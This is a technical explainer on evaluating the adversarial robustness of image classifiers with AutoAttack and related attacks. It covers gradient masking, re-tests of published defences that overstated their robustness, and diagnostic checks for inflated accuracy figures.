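Multiplying the logits by 1,000 keeps the ranking of the labels the same for every picture, so the classifier gives the same answers and is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the second label falls to about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹, and the 32-bit numbers that most networks use cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer rounds that probability to 0 and the first one to 1. Every weight is then zero, so the attack makes no progress. APGD's automatic step size does not help, because any multiple of zero is zero.

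Croce and Hein therefore designed the *difference of logits ratio*, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = − (z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the correct class has the largest, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Logits of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000 give the same loss, since −2,000/4,000 = −0.5. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the loss either. DLR is between −1 and 0 when the predicted label is right and positive when it is wrong.

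An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator of DLR, the gap between the two logits. It avoids the exponentials but still depends on the scale of the logits. Across the models in the comparison, its results were up to 21 points worse than DLR's and never more than 5 points better.

APGD-T uses a targeted form, which pushes the picture towards a particular wrong label t:

− (z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

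The denominator includes the fourth logit because the target may be the label in third place. In that case, the old denominator would equal the numerator, so the loss would stay at −1 and the attack would again have no gradient to follow. The formula needs at least four labels, so APGD-T cannot attack a yes-or-no classifier.

The nine targets are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the unaltered picture. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong labels. On ImageNet, 990 of the 1,000 labels are wrong but never become targets, though any wrong answer still counts as a success. On datasets other than MNIST, the targeted attack was stronger than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons, in one case by 12 points. It also used more computation, with nine runs per picture against five.

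Some networks used in practice have very large logits. In one such CIFAR-10 model, by Atzmon and colleagues, almost every entry of the gradients was zero. APGD-CE lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, which made it look almost perfectly robust, but APGD-T lowered it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant made even plain PGD far more effective.

### FAB: looking for the nearest adversarial example

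*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB. FAB searches for the adversarial example nearest to the original and succeeds if that example is within the budget, whereas PGD searches for any adversarial example within the budget.

Between the true label and a target label runs a *decision boundary*, where the two logits are equal. The boundary is curved, but close to the current picture a flat surface approximates it. FAB calculates this surface from the logits and their gradients. If the budget limits the largest change to any value, the distance to the surface is

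|z_t − z_y| / ‖∇ₓz_t − ∇ₓz_y‖₁

where the bottom of the fraction adds up the sizes of all 3,072 slopes. Suppose the two logits differ by 2 and the slopes add up to 0.5 per colour step. Moving every value by 4 steps in the right direction then reaches the surface. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 changes both parts of the fraction equally, and the answer is still 4.

The search repeats these steps:

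1. Find the point on the surface nearest to the current picture, and the point nearest to the original picture.
2. Move to a weighted average of the two points and slightly beyond it. The weight given to the original keeps the search from drifting away.
3. If the classifier mislabels the new picture, save it if it is the closest so far. Then go a tenth of the way back to the original and carry on.

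A last short search along the line between the original and the best adversarial example brings the example a little closer.

Croce and Hein tried FAB on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues that had no adversarial training. Plain PGD on cross-entropy left the network with 90.2% accuracy. When they divided the logits by a million, PGD reduced accuracy to 12.9% with short steps and 2.5% with longer ones. FAB reduced it to 0.3% on the unmodified network.

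FAB originally used the decision boundaries with all the wrong labels at every step, which takes too much memory when there are 1,000 labels. AutoAttack uses FAB-T, a version that handles one target label at a time. FAB-T still relies on gradients, so it can fail badly when their direction is useless.

### Square Attack: searching without gradients

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed a random search that needs only the scores the classifier gives to the labels:

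1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower the red, green and blue values by the full budget, choosing the direction at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, set the whole square to either the upper or the lower limit.
3. Submit the picture. Keep the change if it reduces the lead of the true label over its closest rival, and discard it otherwise.
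4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's settings start with squares 29 pixels wide, nearly the whole picture, and end with squares of 4 pixels. Nearly all values stay at one of their two limits, where successful adversarial examples usually lie under this kind of budget. The squares suit the networks under attack because most of them scan a picture with small square filters. In a test on a normally trained ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when changing the same number of scattered pixels, each in its own random direction.

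Square Attack never computes a gradient, so masking the gradients does not stop it. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on a defended MNIST model that kept 62.4% accuracy under one run of PGD. A single run of Square Attack reduced the accuracy to 6.1%, while PGD needed 10,000 random starting points to reduce it to 4.1%. However, a search that ignores gradients is usually weaker than one that uses them when the gradients are useful.

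### Why the suite needs different attacks

Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on the full test set. The table gives their results for three models, as percentages of pictures still classified correctly:

| Model | Dataset | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. | CIFAR-10 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
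| Pang et al. | CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Jang et al. | MNIST | 94.05 | 93.56 | 94.74 | 88.00 | 87.99 | 94.61 |

The adversarially trained Carmon model has useful gradients, and the full suite breaks only one more picture out of 10,000 than APGD-T does alone. The Pang model, the network with the oversized logits, has no robustness at all, but an evaluator who used only APGD-CE would have called it the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the study. On the Jang model, the gradient-based attacks each miss at least 5% of the pictures, and Square Attack finds nearly all of them. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST models.

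Attacks with similar scores may succeed on different pictures. On a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang, APGD-T alone reduced accuracy to 29.73% and FAB-T alone to 29.10%, but the four attacks together reduced it to 26.93%.

APGD-T was the most dependable single attack. It was always less than 12 points behind the best attack on a model, while FAB-T was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and APGD-CE up to 89.

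### The 2020 re-test

The main test in the 2020 paper covered 49 deterministic models, which use no random numbers when they classify. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of those. The median difference was about 4 points, so the typical paper had moderately overstated its result. A minority of the models had little or none of the robustness reported for them.

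Some of the small differences may have other causes. Some papers had used only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models because the originals weren't available. Only one model, by Qin and colleagues, scored higher against AutoAttack than in its published test, with 52.84% rather than 52.81%. The published test had run PGD from 180 starting points for 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per picture.

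The re-test also changed the ranking. Zhang and Xu had reported a robust accuracy of 68.7%, the highest for any CIFAR-10 model in the test at a budget of 8/255, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%. A network trained with Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, overtaking several models published as improvements on it. The most robust models all used variants of adversarial training, some with extra training data.

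A verifier had proved that one MNIST model's robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the suite missed adversarial examples for at most 64 of the 10,000 images. Under APGD-T alone, accuracy was 94.88%.

Anyone can verify these reductions without trusting AutoAttack, by checking that each altered picture is within the budget and gets the wrong label. It was less clear how well the suite would do on new models, since Croce and Hein had used many of the same 49 to decide between the targeted and untargeted attacks. They kept adding models to their list in *AutoAttack*, the public repository for the code (Croce and Hein, 2020). One of these, by Jin and Rinard, had a published accuracy of 71.22%, which AutoAttack reduced to 1.35%. But for the top four models on the later CIFAR-10 list, the published figures and AutoAttack's agreed to within 0.04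 percentage points. By then, many researchers were probably running AutoAttack or something equally strong before they published.

The 2020 paper also shows why Croce and Hein call the suite only a minimal test. On Xiao and colleagues' model, which has masked gradients, the suite reduced accuracy to 18.50%, while a longer run of Square Attack alone reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures. In 2021 Croce and Hein added automatic warnings for some cases where the standard suite may not be enough.

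### Other versions

In August 2020 Croce and Hein replaced the untargeted DLR and FAB attacks in the standard version with targeted ones, so a score from earlier that year may come from a different suite. The code also offers AutoAttack+, which takes more compute. It runs both the targeted and untargeted forms of these attacks, with five starting points for each untargeted one, and gives APGD-CE five starting points instead of one.

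Users still have to enter the threat model correctly. The code requires pictures scaled from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 colour steps is entered as 8/255, and the classifier must return logits rather than probabilities. In the normal mode, each later attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break, so the number it breaks shows what it adds rather than its overall strength. To compare the attacks, users need a separate mode that runs each one on every picture.

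#### Budgets on the total change

AutoAttack normally limits either the largest change to any value or the overall distance. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) added a version with an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes. This allows an attacker to make large changes to a few values. A common L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, where each value ranges from 0 to 1.

Earlier L1 attacks left part of this budget unused. With a total budget of 1, for example, a gradient step might move two values in an image from 0.9 and 0.5 to 1.9 and 0.9. The older methods first shrank the changes until they added up to 1, which gives 1.7 and 0.7. They then cut 1.7 to 1, the highest value allowed in an image. This leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.2, which use only 0.3 of the budget. Croce and Hein's projection applies both limits together and gives 1.0 and 0.9, which uses 0.5. Croce and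 Hein also found that the search works better if it starts with three times the real budget, continues with twice the real budget and spends the last 40% of its steps within the real budget.

#### Randomised models

The code has a version called "rand" for models that use random numbers when they classify. It runs APGD with the cross-entropy and untargeted DLR losses, and averages 20 gradients at each step, using the EOT method from 2018. It leaves out FAB because FAB's adversarial examples lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct label.

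The 2020 paper tested six randomised models on CIFAR-10, three of them at two budgets, for a total of nine cases. In some cases it also used a form of Square Attack that averages over repeated queries. Measured accuracy was below the published figure in all nine, by more than 10 percentage points in seven and more than 25 in three. One model by Yang and colleagues had a published accuracy of 52.8% but a measured accuracy of 26.3%. Attacks using the cross-entropy loss did better than those using the DLR loss in every case. Raising the cross-entropy loss keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true label after the predicted label has flipped, which gives the adversarial example some margin against the next random draw.

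Only three of the nine cases tested the averaging of gradients. The other six involved three closely related models by Grathwohl and colleagues in which randomness played little part. Croce and Hein attacked one of these models without averaging and reused the resulting adversarial examples on the other two.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports a flaw in AutoAttack's code for randomised models. The program accepted an adversarial example after a single wrong answer, which a randomised model may give by chance. It can therefore keep a weak example that the model classifies correctly on the next try, which makes the measured accuracy too high. The proposed fix runs the model 20 times on each candidate and keeps the one the model misclassifies most often. On three defences that clean pictures with a diffusion model before classifying them, this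 lowered the measured accuracy from 62.11% to 56.25%, from 57.81% to 46.88% and from 50.20% to 40.62%. Evaluators who use "rand" should check whether their copy of the code contains the fix.

### What each attack adds

The full suite takes a long time to run, and most of that time goes into the last two attacks. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, measured what each attack contributes by adding them one at a time. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and four models, three of them ordinary robust models from the RobustBench collection and the fourth the model by Xiao and colleagues. These are the results for one of the ordinary models, a wide network trained with generated pictures, and for the Xiao model, at a budget of 8/255:

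| Attacks run | Ordinary model: success rate | Time | Masked gradients: success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 74 s | 64.3% | 22 s |
| plus APGD-T | 32.2% | 556 s | 75.6% | 193 s |
| plus FAB-T | 32.2% | 1,258 s | 75.6% | 359 s |
| plus Square Attack | 32.2% | 2,449 s | 86.5% | 672 s |

On each of the three ordinary models, FAB-T and Square Attack together added at most about 0.2 points but took up roughly three quarters of the running time. On the Xiao model, Square Attack added about 10 points.

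Melis and colleagues also switched random starting points and EOT on and off. Neither made a consistent difference, and most of the changes were 0.1 points or less. The EOT result is unsurprising because none of the four models is random, so repeating the calculation gives the same gradient each time. This result is no reason to leave EOT out when testing a randomised defence.

They recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full suite for cases where the evaluator suspects masked gradients. This saves a lot of computation on familiar kinds of model, such as another variant of adversarial training. It is risky for a new defence, because evaluators usually don't suspect masking when it is there. Running Square Attack on a random sample of the images that survive APGD is a safeguard that needs less computation than the full suite. If it breaks none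 of 200, it would probably break fewer than about 1.5% of all the survivors. On the Xiao model, this check would reveal the gap immediately.

Researchers already use shortened versions of the suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the runs from 100 steps to 40 and uses 2,500 test images, a quarter of the full set. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the RobustBench scores for the same models. The paper treats comparisons between its own models as unaffected because all of them were tested the same way. That holds if the shorter attack overestimates accuracy by about the same amount for each model, which is likely for similar networks but less likely for one with a new kind of defence. With 2,500 images, a score near 70% also has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is larger than the gap to RobustBench.

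## Signs that an AutoAttack result is too high

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack's figure is probably close to the truth, but for a new kind of defence it can be far too high. Some further checks often reveal the problem, and most of them need only about 1,000 pictures. For a static model, a sensible order is:

1. Compare Square Attack with the gradient-based attacks. If Square Attack breaks many pictures that the others missed, the gradients are misleading the search.
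2. Run PGD for 1, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. Accuracy should fall as the number of steps grows. If a single step beats many, following the gradient leads the search into dead ends.
3. Raise the perturbation budget in stages to the full colour range. At that point the attacker can swap any picture for one of another class, so accuracy has to reach zero. If it levels off or rises, the attack is failing.
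4. Record the largest entry of the gradient at each step. If it is exactly zero, PGD cannot move, and the picture survives whether it is robust or not.
5. Restart the attacks from new random points. Accuracy should soon stop falling. If it is still falling after 20 restarts, success depends on a lucky start, and the true figure is lower still.

A useful first check is to classify the same picture twice and confirm that the logits are identical. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, point out that a model accidentally left in training mode may keep switching off random units, which randomises an otherwise static model.

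### The automatic warning

AutoAttack automatically compares Square Attack with the gradient-based attacks, and prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than a further 0.2 percentage points. That means more than 20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set, but only three or more on a sample of 1,000, so a warning on the smaller sample is weaker evidence. It also warns about models that have zero gradients, use random numbers or run an optimisation loop while classifying.

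You can't tell from a warning how far off the figure is. Warnings should be common on MNIST, where Square Attack usually does best, yet AutoAttack's figure for the MNIST model with a verified lower bound was off by less than a percentage point.

An AutoAttack result can also be too high when there is no warning. Boytsov and colleagues placed a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the new network, for at most one pass through the data. Every operation in the combined model had a usable gradient, so nothing in its design suggested gradient masking. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points, but a variant of BPDA succeeded on nearly every image. Square Attack was partly effective against single models of this kind, but it failed when the defence picked one of three such models at random for each query. One of these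 random ensembles kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for that ensemble. AutoAttack warns about randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues call the message easy to miss.

A transfer attack is a useful second black-box test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) evaluates a randomised network that showed no problem on the other checks. Longer PGD runs kept lowering its accuracy, and Square Attack left accuracy at 81.81%, higher than the 76.63% under AutoAttack's version for randomised models. But adversarial examples computed on a different network lowered accuracy below 76.63%, so the paper does not present 76.63% as the worst case.

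### The Xiao model

The warning exists because of a CIFAR-10 model by Xiao and colleagues. Each layer of their network keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept and make the output jump, so the gradient at one point gives little information about nearby points.

Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for their model. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of that drop. In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%, which means that three fifths of the images AutoAttack had counted as robust were not. When that paper appeared, the model was the only one on the leaderboard that the warning had flagged.

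*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) also reports a case in which more computation mattered. The target was an adversarially trained network with the same defence, attacked at a budget of 4/255. AutoAttack left it with 64.91% accuracy. The paper's own tool lowered accuracy only to 63.56% under its normal time limit, but to 17.70% with 30 seconds per picture for each attack. That run took 38 hours, compared with less than three for AutoAttack.

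### Adaptive AutoAttack

The tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, automates part of what an expert does when fitting an attack to a defence. It searches through combinations of known techniques:

- eight attack algorithms, among them FGSM, PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack, with their settings, random restarts and EOT;
- five loss functions, which can aim at one wrong label or at any, and can use either logits or probabilities;
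- changes to the network under attack, either deleting a layer or using BPDA to replace its backward pass.

The program first looks for the version of the network that is easiest to attack, using APGD-CE as a trial attack and testing every layer it could delete and every place where it could use BPDA. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 pictures and keeps the best 16, doubles the number of pictures and keeps the best 4, and doubles again to choose one. It sets aside the pictures this attack breaks and searches for another attack on the rest, normally until it has three. The program uses the modified network only to produce candidate pictures, which must fool the original model to count.

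The program can also choose which function BPDA substitutes for a non-differentiable step when computing gradients. Against thermometer encoding, the identity function left 18.5% accuracy, while a small trained network left 3.7%. Against a defence based on JPEG compression, the identity function worked best, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared with 14.9%.

Yao and colleagues compared Adaptive AutoAttack with AutoAttack on 24 defended models. To make the comparison fair, they added BPDA to AutoAttack where a model needed it and used the "rand" version for randomised models. On 10 of the 24, Adaptive AutoAttack found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the pictures. The two largest gains depended on extra computation. On the Xiao network, the gain under the normal time limit was only 1.35 points. The other large gain was on a model by Stutz and colleagues that can reject suspicious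 pictures. Its robust accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 39.54% under a sequence of three attacks, and 26.87% under a sequence of eight.

On five of the best adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the two tools agreed to within 0.08 points. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent evidence, because every attack the search chose for those models was a form of APGD. Yao and colleagues report that the chosen attacks ran 1.5 to 3.6 times as fast as AutoAttack on these models, but this excludes the search, which took 9 to 13 hours per model. With the search included, AutoAttack was faster on all five.

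The program could not invent a technique missing from its library. Yao and colleagues compared it with attacks designed by hand for three of the defences. On the Stutz model it reached 26.87%, beating the best published result of 31.6%. On a detector by Hu and colleagues, it stopped at 3.07%, while a hand-made attack had reached 0%. For another network with the Xiao defence, they removed from the library the attack already known to work, which estimates gradients from queries at nearby points. The search then reached 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for the missing attack. It also does not account for running time, so it may choose a slow attack when a fast one exists. In 2021 Yao and colleagues thought that automation could not design truly new attacks. AI agents have since begun to design such attacks against language models.

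### Gradients lost to rounding

Masked gradients can occur in networks that have no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in the bubble next to a candidate's name. In one small network, the gradient was zero on PGD's first step for all 1,000 bubbles tested.

One mark received logits of 49.2 for "filled" and −48.6 for "empty". Its gradient vanished because the computer rounded the probability of "empty", about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, to zero. A similar-looking mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still gave a usable gradient. Random starting points do not reliably fix the problem, because the gradient may be zero again at the next step.

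The budget check clearly showed the fault. These are the accuracies under APGD of two networks of the same design, one trained only on clear marks and the other on a mixture that included doubtful ones. The margin loss uses only the numerator of DLR because the full loss needs at least three labels.

| Training data | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
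| Clear marks | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks | margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Mixture | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Mixture | margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both networks fail the check under cross-entropy. At 8/255, changing the loss makes no difference to the result for the network trained on clear marks, but the other network's result drops from 30.4% to zero. A failed check shows that an attack is failing somewhere, but the tester has to repair the attack and run it again to find out whether the figure at the chosen budget is wrong.

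Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how to scale the logits so that rounding does the least harm. With two labels, where z₁ is the correct logit and the attacker multiplies both logits by c, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

c · (1 − p₁) · ∇ₓ(z₂ − z₁)

The important quantity is the *relative error*, the rounding error divided by the size of the gradient. The factor in front of the gradient is c · (1 − p₁). If c is large, p₁ is so close to 1 that 1 − p₁ is lost to rounding. If c is very small, the whole product is small. The product is largest at a value of c in between, which with two labels makes the scaled gap between the logits about 1.28. For the ballot mark with a gap of 97.8, c should therefore be about 0.013, which makes the factor about 0.003 instead of 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

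With more labels, the best c depends on all the logits, so Yu and colleagues recompute it at every step. The network by Atzmon and colleagues has very large logits, which had made APGD-CE fail. On that network, 100 steps of PGD left 79.12% accuracy with plain cross-entropy and 40.12% with the rescaled version. AutoAttack left 39.77%.

This does not show that AutoAttack's figures are too high, because the new loss did not go below them on any model in the comparison. AutoAttack already includes the DLR loss to deal with large logits. The benefit is mainly speed, since a single 100-step attack came within 0.4 points of the full suite on most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Rounding also isn't the only reason gradient attacks fail. On one CIFAR-10 model trained with MMA, the rescaled attack left 47.05% accuracy and AutoAttack left 39.76%. Most of the benefit comes from rescaling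 at all rather than from the choice of scale, since an earlier version that set the gap to 1 was never more than 0.2 points worse. The theory bounds the worst-case rounding error and does not describe the errors in a typical attack.

### Masking that depends on the random seed

Adversarial training can produce masked gradients by accident. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, several times with TRADES. Only the random seed changed between runs. Two of the runs gave these accuracies, in percent:

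| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 23.93 | 21.28 | 21.67 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 19.24 | 18.85 | 19.20 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

Judged by PGD accuracy, the unstable network looks like the better of the two, but it is about half as robust as the other under AutoAttack. The unstable network's accuracy is more than 6 points lower under Square Attack alone than under any of the gradient attacks. The AutoAttack result of 10.42% may therefore also be too high, although Li and colleagues use AutoAttack as their reference.

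A TRADES run counted as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 3 (the weight TRADES gives to robustness), batches of 256 pictures and a learning rate of 0.1, 7 of 10 runs were unstable. None were unstable with β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, only 1 of 18 runs was unstable, so most TRADES results on that dataset are probably unaffected. All of these tests used one small architecture, ResNet-18.

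Li and colleagues also tracked a measure called the *first-order stationary condition*, or FOSC. For a picture xₖ that an attack has reached after k steps, it is

FOSC(xₖ) = max over allowed δ of ⟨x + δ − xₖ, ∇ₓL(xₖ)⟩

FOSC is how much more the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient at xₖ held everywhere. Suppose the loss rises by 0.5 for each step up in a colour value, and the budget is 8 steps. If the attack has already raised the value by 8, that value adds nothing to FOSC. If the attack has lowered it by 8, the value could still rise by 16, so it adds 0.5 × 16 = 8. A high FOSC after many steps means that the attack has not converged.

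In one unstable run, FOSC jumped in the 102nd pass through the training data while accuracy under PGD barely moved, so a developer watching only PGD accuracy would probably have missed the change. Some runs recovered on their own. Li and colleagues also triggered recovery by adding random noise to the images in ten batches after a jump. This cut the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack from 14.7 to 4.5 points, close to the 4.3 points of regular runs.

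### The Auto-ART diagnostics

Talluri's AUTO-ART (2026) includes software that checks for masking before the long attacks begin. It measures the average size of the gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, and how much the gradient changes when a little noise is added to the picture. It reports masking if at least two of these exceed their thresholds.

The paper reports a detection rate of 92% on 12 set-ups known to have masked gradients. Talluri chose the gradient-size threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 set-ups, so the software may do worse on others. The paper doesn't report how often the software wrongly flags models without masked gradients.

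The gradient-size signal is questionable. Talluri calls it FOSC, but it is not the measure Li and colleagues used. It treats large gradients as suspicious, so the zero gradients of the ballot classifiers would not trigger it. It exceeded its threshold for two of ten RobustBench models. One was a network by Wong and colleagues with 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under the rescaled gradient attack of Yu and colleagues is 43.57%, so its gradients appear to work well and the flag was probably a false alarm.

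AUTO-ART also has a quick score for ranking models, based on how well a network separates the classes internally. On the same ten models, its ranking agreed fairly well with AutoAttack's (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The score can help decide which models to test first, but it cannot show that AutoAttack is wrong, because the score itself was judged by its agreement with AutoAttack's ranking.

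### Accepting the figure, changing the attack or writing a new one

It is reasonable to accept AutoAttack's figure when the model uses a familiar kind of defence, such as another variant of adversarial training, and all the checks look normal. Adaptive AutoAttack made only tiny gains on such models, so further testing would probably change the result by less than the sampling error.

If a check fails in a way that suggests a cause, the tester can change that one part of the attack:

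- For zero gradients, rescale the logits or use a loss that does not depend on their size.
- If Square Attack finds many extra pictures, restart it 30 times, as Croce and colleagues did.
- If one layer has no usable gradient, apply BPDA to it and try more than one stand-in.
- If restarts still help, continue until accuracy levels off.

Adaptive AutoAttack can try many of these changes automatically.

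A defence that adds its own mechanism needs an adaptive attack even if every check looks normal, and so does a model whose accuracy keeps falling with each repair. Boytsov and colleagues could design such an attack because they had built the defence and knew that its front part barely changed the picture. Skipping that part on the backward pass was enough to break a model that had withstood 250 steps of PGD per picture.

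## Testing defences that purify, randomise or adapt to each input

A test-time defence does extra computation on each picture, which can make AutoAttack fail even when the defence adds no robustness. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine such defences in 2022, and their results show how this happens.

Seven of the nine defences purify the picture. Hwang and colleagues' defence, for example, uses a second network to estimate the probability that a picture has been tampered with. The defence changes the picture in ten small steps to lower that estimate, much as PGD changes a picture to raise a loss, and then passes the result to a fixed classifier. The other two defences adapt the model. Chen, Li and Zhang's defence adds corrections to the signals inside the network and computes new ones for every picture.

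All nine contain a loop of this sort, which makes gradient attacks harder. Many purifiers move each colour value by a fixed amount, up or down depending on the sign of a slope. Suppose a value is 100 and the purifier raises it to 104. If the attacker changes the value to 103 and the sign flips, the purifier lowers it to 99, so the attacker's increase of 3 lowers the output by 5. The sign function is flat on both sides of its jump, so the gradient doesn't reflect this effect. BPDA with "no change" as the stand-in also misses this effect, and becomes less accurate as the loop gets longer. If every step is smooth, the gradient exists but may vanish or explode.

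APGD uses comparisons between queries to set its step size, and Square Attack uses them to accept or reject a change. If the defence draws new random numbers for every query, the results of some of these comparisons depend on chance.

The loops are also slow. Running AutoAttack on 1,000 pictures took about 40 minutes for one of the ordinary models described earlier. At 518 times as long per picture, the same run would take about two weeks.

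### The nine defences

Croce and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence except for its random numbers. They tested on CIFAR-10, mostly with 1,000 pictures, at a budget of 8/255 (2/255 for the defence by Chen, Li and Zhang). The last column gives the accuracy of the underlying static model under attack.

| Defence | What it does | Attack | Inference time | Published | Re-test | Static model |
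|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon et al. | adds noise, then removes it | APGD, EOT | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Shi et al. | changes the picture until two altered copies of it get similar outputs | APGD, BPDA | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Qian et al. | takes one step towards what a second network rates as clean | APGD | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Chen, Li and Zhang | corrects signals inside the network | APGD, BPDA | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
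| Hwang et al. | removes signs of tampering | APGD, BPDA | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Kang et al. | adds a layer that solves a differential equation | transferred APGD | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Wu et al. | raises the loss summed over all labels | transferred APGD, BPDA, EOT | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Mao et al. | adjusts the picture to fit a learned measure of natural structure | APGD, BPDA, EOT | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
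| Alfarra et al. | raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | RayS | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

In the last five rows, the static model was already adversarially trained, and none of the defences improved on it. Croce and colleagues conclude that four of them weaken it. For Mao's defence, the evidence of harm is weak because the difference is only about ten pictures in 1,000. But a better attack could only lower the defended score further, so the defence is unlikely to make the model much more robust.

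Yoon's defence produced the largest real gain in accuracy, from zero to 33.7%. Yoon and colleagues had tested it with BPDA, although every step of their purifier has a usable gradient. Croce and colleagues computed that gradient directly, using only ten attack steps and averaging the gradient over 200 random runs at each step.

Shi and colleagues had attacked the static model with FGSM and transferred the resulting images to the full defence. FGSM often beat PGD in their tests, which is a well-known sign of a faulty evaluation. Their purifier repeats a five-step search for each of its eleven perturbation budgets and keeps the version with the lowest loss, which explains most of the 518-fold increase in computation. Croce and colleagues used BPDA, but averaged the gradients at the intermediate and final purified pictures, rather than using only the final one, to push the whole purification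 path towards a wrong label. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 3.7%.

Alfarra's defence could hardly have worked. It changes the picture to make the classifier more confident in the label it already prefers, so the answer stays the same apart from rounding errors. But high confidence almost everywhere flattens the loss, which disables both gradient attacks and score-based attacks such as Square Attack. RayS, which uses only the predicted label, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with 10,000 queries, both with and without the defence. Adversarial examples transferred from the static model lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

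Chen, Li and Zhang had argued that an adaptive attack on their defence was infeasible. Croce and colleagues had to train their own copy, which had 34.5% accuracy under the original kind of attack, instead of the published 50%. When they treated the final corrections as constants in computing gradients, the same 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%.

In one result that favours a defence, Hwang's purifier raised accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, from 10.5% to 29.1% at a budget of 12/255. A longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. Standard adversarial training gives more than 40% on the same task, without the purifier's slower inference.

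### The clean-image trap

Transferring adversarial examples from the static model takes less computation than any other test of a defence built on top of it. But the results can be badly misleading when the examples come from AutoAttack. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture if it fails to find an adversarial example or if the classifier already mislabelled the picture. Most of the pictures transferred from a robust source model are therefore clean.

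Kang's defence is built on a TRADES network that keeps 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, so of 1,000 pictures, AutoAttack returned at least 539 unchanged. The altered pictures were weak attacks, because AutoAttack stops once the source model makes a mistake and does not try to make the model more confident in it. Kang's defence scored 60.9% on the full set of 1,000, an apparent gain of 7 points over the static TRADES network.

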